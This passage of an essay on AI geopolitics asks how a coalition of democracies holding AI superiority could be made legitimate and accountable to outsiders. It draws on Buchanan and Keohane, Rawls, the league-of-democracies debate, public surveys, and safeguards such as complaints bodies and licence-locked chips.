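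A coalition could probably get enough democracies to consent. The third condition would be harder to meet if an agreement that included China were both feasible and better. A coalition that claimed to hold AI for humanity but kept most of the gains for its members would fail the fourth. Buchanan and Keohane illustrate this kind of failure with research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its loan conditions for countries with powerful patrons.

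The existing arrangements do worst on the fifth condition. The US government did not publish its June letter to Anthropic, and foreigners had no procedure for challenging it. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet. The buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong. An AI coalition would have a better reason for secrecy than the dealer, but it could still show its evidence to independent inspectors in confidence.

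They add that it matters whom an institution answers to. The World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. A coalition that submitted every decision to the US Congress and the Japanese parliament could be just as accountable and still neglect people in Lagos.

Buchanan and Keohane chose a fairly modest standard because most global institutions have no armies and cannot force anyone to obey. A bloc with military superiority could do far more damage if it went wrong, so it should meet at least their five conditions.

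### Answering for force before and after using it

Two years earlier, Buchanan and Keohane had proposed that a state wanting to attack before a threat became imminent should first present its evidence to the UN Security Council. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. An impartial body would investigate afterwards. If the attack proved unjustified, the attackers would face penalties, and if the danger had been real, the states that had opposed action could face them instead. The philosopher Steven Lee criticised their argument in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005).

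Suppose the coalition believed that a data centre near Chengdu was weeks away from producing an uncontrollable superintelligence. Under this proposal, the coalition would have to show its evidence before disabling the centre. Investigators would later examine the surviving machines and interview the engineers. If they found only an ordinary weather model, the coalition would owe compensation. Officials who expected this investigation would have a reason to check their intelligence more carefully.

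But the coalition would first be presenting its case to its own members, or to states much like them. And if the attack left it with the only superintelligence, nobody else would be strong enough to penalise it afterwards, so the threat of penalties would not restrain it.

By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had become sceptical of letting a democratic coalition authorise force. They preferred agreements in which a state chooses in advance which other states may intervene, for example to reverse a coup. Nigeria could sign such an agreement for AI, allowing named countries to shut down a dangerous system on its territory. This would be real authorisation by an outsider, but China's government would be unlikely to sign anything similar, and Chinese citizens cannot sign on their own behalf.

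### The league of democracies

American scholars had a related dispute between 2006 and 2008. In *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law* (2006), John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed a Concert of Democracies, whose members would hold free elections and protect rights through independent courts. If the United Nations failed to act in a crisis, the members could authorise force by a large majority, with no vetoes. Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay made a similar proposal in "Democracies of the World, Unite" (2007) and thought about 60 countries could qualify. John McCain adopted the idea of a league in his 2008 presidential campaign.

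Thomas Carothers, of the Carnegie Endowment, replied that sharing a form of government doesn't make democracies agree about foreign policy. India, Brazil and South Africa often opposed Washington, and after the Iraq war many governments would suspect that the league was a way for the United States to bypass the UN. Charles Kupchan argued that the league would also deepen the division with China and Russia, whose help the democracies needed on many problems. McCain lost the election, and the league never formed.

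An AI coalition has more to offer its members than the league did. India might see little value in another summit but a lot in advanced chips, and it has joined Pax Silica. These benefits partly answer Carothers, but they also make membership weaker evidence that a country approves of the coalition's aims. If a Chinese laboratory's mistake could harm everyone, Kupchan's objection is stronger for AI than it was for the league in 2008.

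Ikenberry and Slaughter gave no member a veto, a safeguard that advocates of the AI coalition could copy. With 60 members, the United States might then lose a vote. But it would still own most of the computing power, so it could ignore the result more easily than a small member such as Mauritius could.

The political philosopher John Rawls would have objected to excluding every undemocratic society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal societies should treat some undemocratic ones, which he called "decent", as equals. A decent society does not attack others, respects basic human rights, consults its people through representative groups and answers dissenters sincerely. His example was Kazanistan, an imaginary country where only Muslims can hold high office but people of other faiths may worship freely and serve in the army.

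Rawls thought that liberal governments should not pay decent peoples to become more liberal, because a people should make such changes for itself. Amodei's 2024 bargain, which required support for promoting democracy, would therefore be disrespectful to a country like Kazanistan. Amodei's later entry standards fit Rawls's view better because they concern how a government uses AI.

Few real autocracies would qualify as decent by Rawls's standard. China fails because of its treatment of people in Xinjiang, and Iran fails because it imprisons and executes dissidents. Singapore would have a better claim. So Rawls gives the coalition a reason to let some undemocratic governments help write its rules, but he gives no voice to people whose governments fail his test, such as those in China.

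### Who can speak for people whose government silences them?

China's government can negotiate for people in Chengdu and carry out what it agrees to, but it would not complain on their behalf about its own surveillance. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, the ambassador of the overthrown elected government kept the country's UN seat for several years, but China has no comparable government in exile.

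Exiles can say what people at home cannot, but they are not typical of those people, and some want power for themselves. Before the invasion of Iraq, Ahmed Chalabi's exile group introduced American officials to defectors who told them false stories about Saddam Hussein's weapons. A coalition that wanted to restrict China would be tempted to listen most to the exiles who agreed with it.

Surveys reach more typical people, and researchers can protect those who answer. In a list experiment, half the respondents see, say, three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three and a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but no one has revealed whether they do. When Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China in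 2020, they found that between 50% and 70% of respondents supported the Communist Party, compared with over 90% when asked directly.

The survey shows that many Chinese people hide their opposition, and that exiles would be wrong to assume that almost everybody shares theirs. But a survey covers only the questions that somebody chose to ask, and people cannot use it to withdraw their support later.

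A citizens' assembly gives its members time to learn about a subject before they decide. Organisers choose the members by lottery, as they did for a global assembly on climate change in 2021. An assembly of 1,000 that matched the world's population would have about 170 members from China and nearly 30 from Nigeria. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks such processes by how much power they have. At the lowest level, the assembly only advises. Higher up, its decisions take effect unless the authority vetoes them, and above that they are binding. At a higher level still, an assembly starts automatically when some condition is met, such as a company preparing to release a new model.

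Ovadya and colleagues use Anthropic's 2023 experiment as an example of public advice. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI model, and Anthropic used one of the resulting clauses in a model it released. No foreigners took part. Including people in China would be much harder, because their government could stop them from attending, choose its own supporters instead, or punish participants afterwards. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving binding power to an assembly that cannot resist this kind of interference.

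The remaining possibility is an independent advocate, like the guardian who takes the uncle to court on the children's behalf. In 1999 the World Bank planned to help China resettle about 58,000 poor farmers, many of them in an area of Qinghai province where Tibetans and Mongolians lived. The International Campaign for Tibet, based in Washington, complained to the bank's Inspection Panel on behalf of local people. Investigators visited the area, described a climate of fear, and found that the bank had broken several of its own rules. China then withdrew its request for the money and said it would pay for the scheme itself.

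The complaint stopped the bank from taking part, but it did not stop the Chinese government. A complaint process with the same limit would still be valuable for AI, since a person in Chengdu needs someone to restrain the coalition as well as her rulers. The advocate would have to be independent of both. A coalition could let human rights bodies and several non-member countries choose the advocate for a single long term, and pay the advocate from a fund that the coalition could not cut.

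An advocate is much better suited to contesting decisions than to authorising them. She could use hospital records and doctors' testimony to show that chip controls are killing patients. But she could not say that people in Chengdu accept the coalition's rule without knowing what they would choose after a free debate, which they have never been able to hold.

### What people outside say

Outsiders who can speak freely favour neither the United States nor China. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

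These figures give some support to the idea that people would prefer democracies to China, but the democratic power they trust most is the EU, not the United States, which would lead the coalition. Pew's question was about regulating AI, and someone who trusts the EU to write rules may not want it to have military superiority. China also had a better general reputation than the United States in the Democracy Perception Index, a survey from the same spring. Across about 100 countries, more people viewed the United States negatively than positively, while the reverse was true of China.

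By 2026 some writers were arguing that the choice between Washington and Beijing was itself the problem. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and found that the bodies agreed on much of what AI rules should achieve, such as accountability and data protection, but used different methods. ASEAN wants governments to tell people when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures. In 2024 the African Union called for global AI rules to reflect the views of the Global South.

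Governments agree on written statements more easily than on enforcement, and many of the governments in both organisations are unelected. But both organisations already have positions on AI, so they could fill seats or nominate inspectors without waiting for a new world institution.

Other writers want weaker countries to have more power. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how developers build and test AI. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, published in The Korea Times, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum on AI safety, suggests that middle powers pool their researchers and computing budgets. Pooling would give them leverage and a stronger claim to help verify what the leading developers are doing. Countries such as Canada or South Korea would benefit first, and Nigeria would benefit only if they invited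 it to join.

### Which safeguards could bind a very powerful bloc?

International organisations have already tried the main devices that outsiders might ask for:

| Device | Where it has been tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | The Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria | Donors and recipients each have ten votes, and decisions need two-thirds of both groups |
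| Complaints body | The World Bank's Inspection Panel | People harmed by projects can get an investigation, but the panel cannot order a remedy |
| Outside audit | UN nuclear inspectors in Iraq | In March 2003 they exposed forged evidence of uranium purchases, and the United States invaded anyway |
| Expiry dates | European Union sanctions on Russia | Most lapse unless all members renew them, but in 2025 the EU froze Russia's central bank assets indefinitely |
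| Open admission criteria | Joining the European Union | North Macedonia changed its name to end a dispute with Greece, then France and Bulgaria blocked its talks |

Reserved seats help outsiders only if they carry enough votes to block a decision. If outsiders had three seats out of ten and a simple majority decided, the coalition could outvote them every time. Published admission criteria aren't enough either, because a member with a grievance can still refuse a country that meets them all. To prevent this, an independent court would have to decide whether a country had met the criteria.

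The effect of an expiry date also depends on who decides about renewal. If each renewal needed the votes of outside countries, the coalition would have to persuade them or let the restriction end.

The strongest example of a complaints body is the ombudsperson for the UN Security Council's al-Qaeda sanctions list. The Council requires states to freeze the assets of people it suspects of links with al-Qaeda. At first, people on the list had no independent way to get off it. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU rules that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had not had a fair hearing. The Council then created the ombudsperson to hear such cases. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless every member of the sanctions committee rejects it or the full Council votes to keep the name.

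The Council gave way partly because it needed European governments to carry out its sanctions, and European courts would not let them. A coalition with overwhelming power might not need help from any outside government. Most of the people who could still restrain it would be insiders, such as its judges, legislators and engineers.

These insiders sometimes protect foreigners. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts, and a judge later ordered the release of Lakhdar Boumediene, who had brought the case. But the United States was holding those prisoners, and in 2020 the same court said that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A person in Chengdu would therefore need a new law or treaty that let her advocate sue in the coalition's courts. Congress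 could repeal that law, though it would have to do so in public.

Outsiders could also ask for physical control over part of the system. Researchers have proposed AI chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new licence code. If seven countries held the codes, including three outside the coalition, and any five had to approve each renewal, the coalition could not keep the chips running at full speed without the approval of at least one outside country. An expiry date enforced this way would be harder to ignore than one written only into a treaty.

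The keyholders would gain a dangerous power, since three of them could shut down hospitals that relied on the chips or demand favours for keeping them open. Engineers would also have to prove that nobody could remove the lock. A coalition with enough factories could build new chips without the lock, so the outside countries would need to inspect those factories before the coalition became strong enough to refuse inspection.
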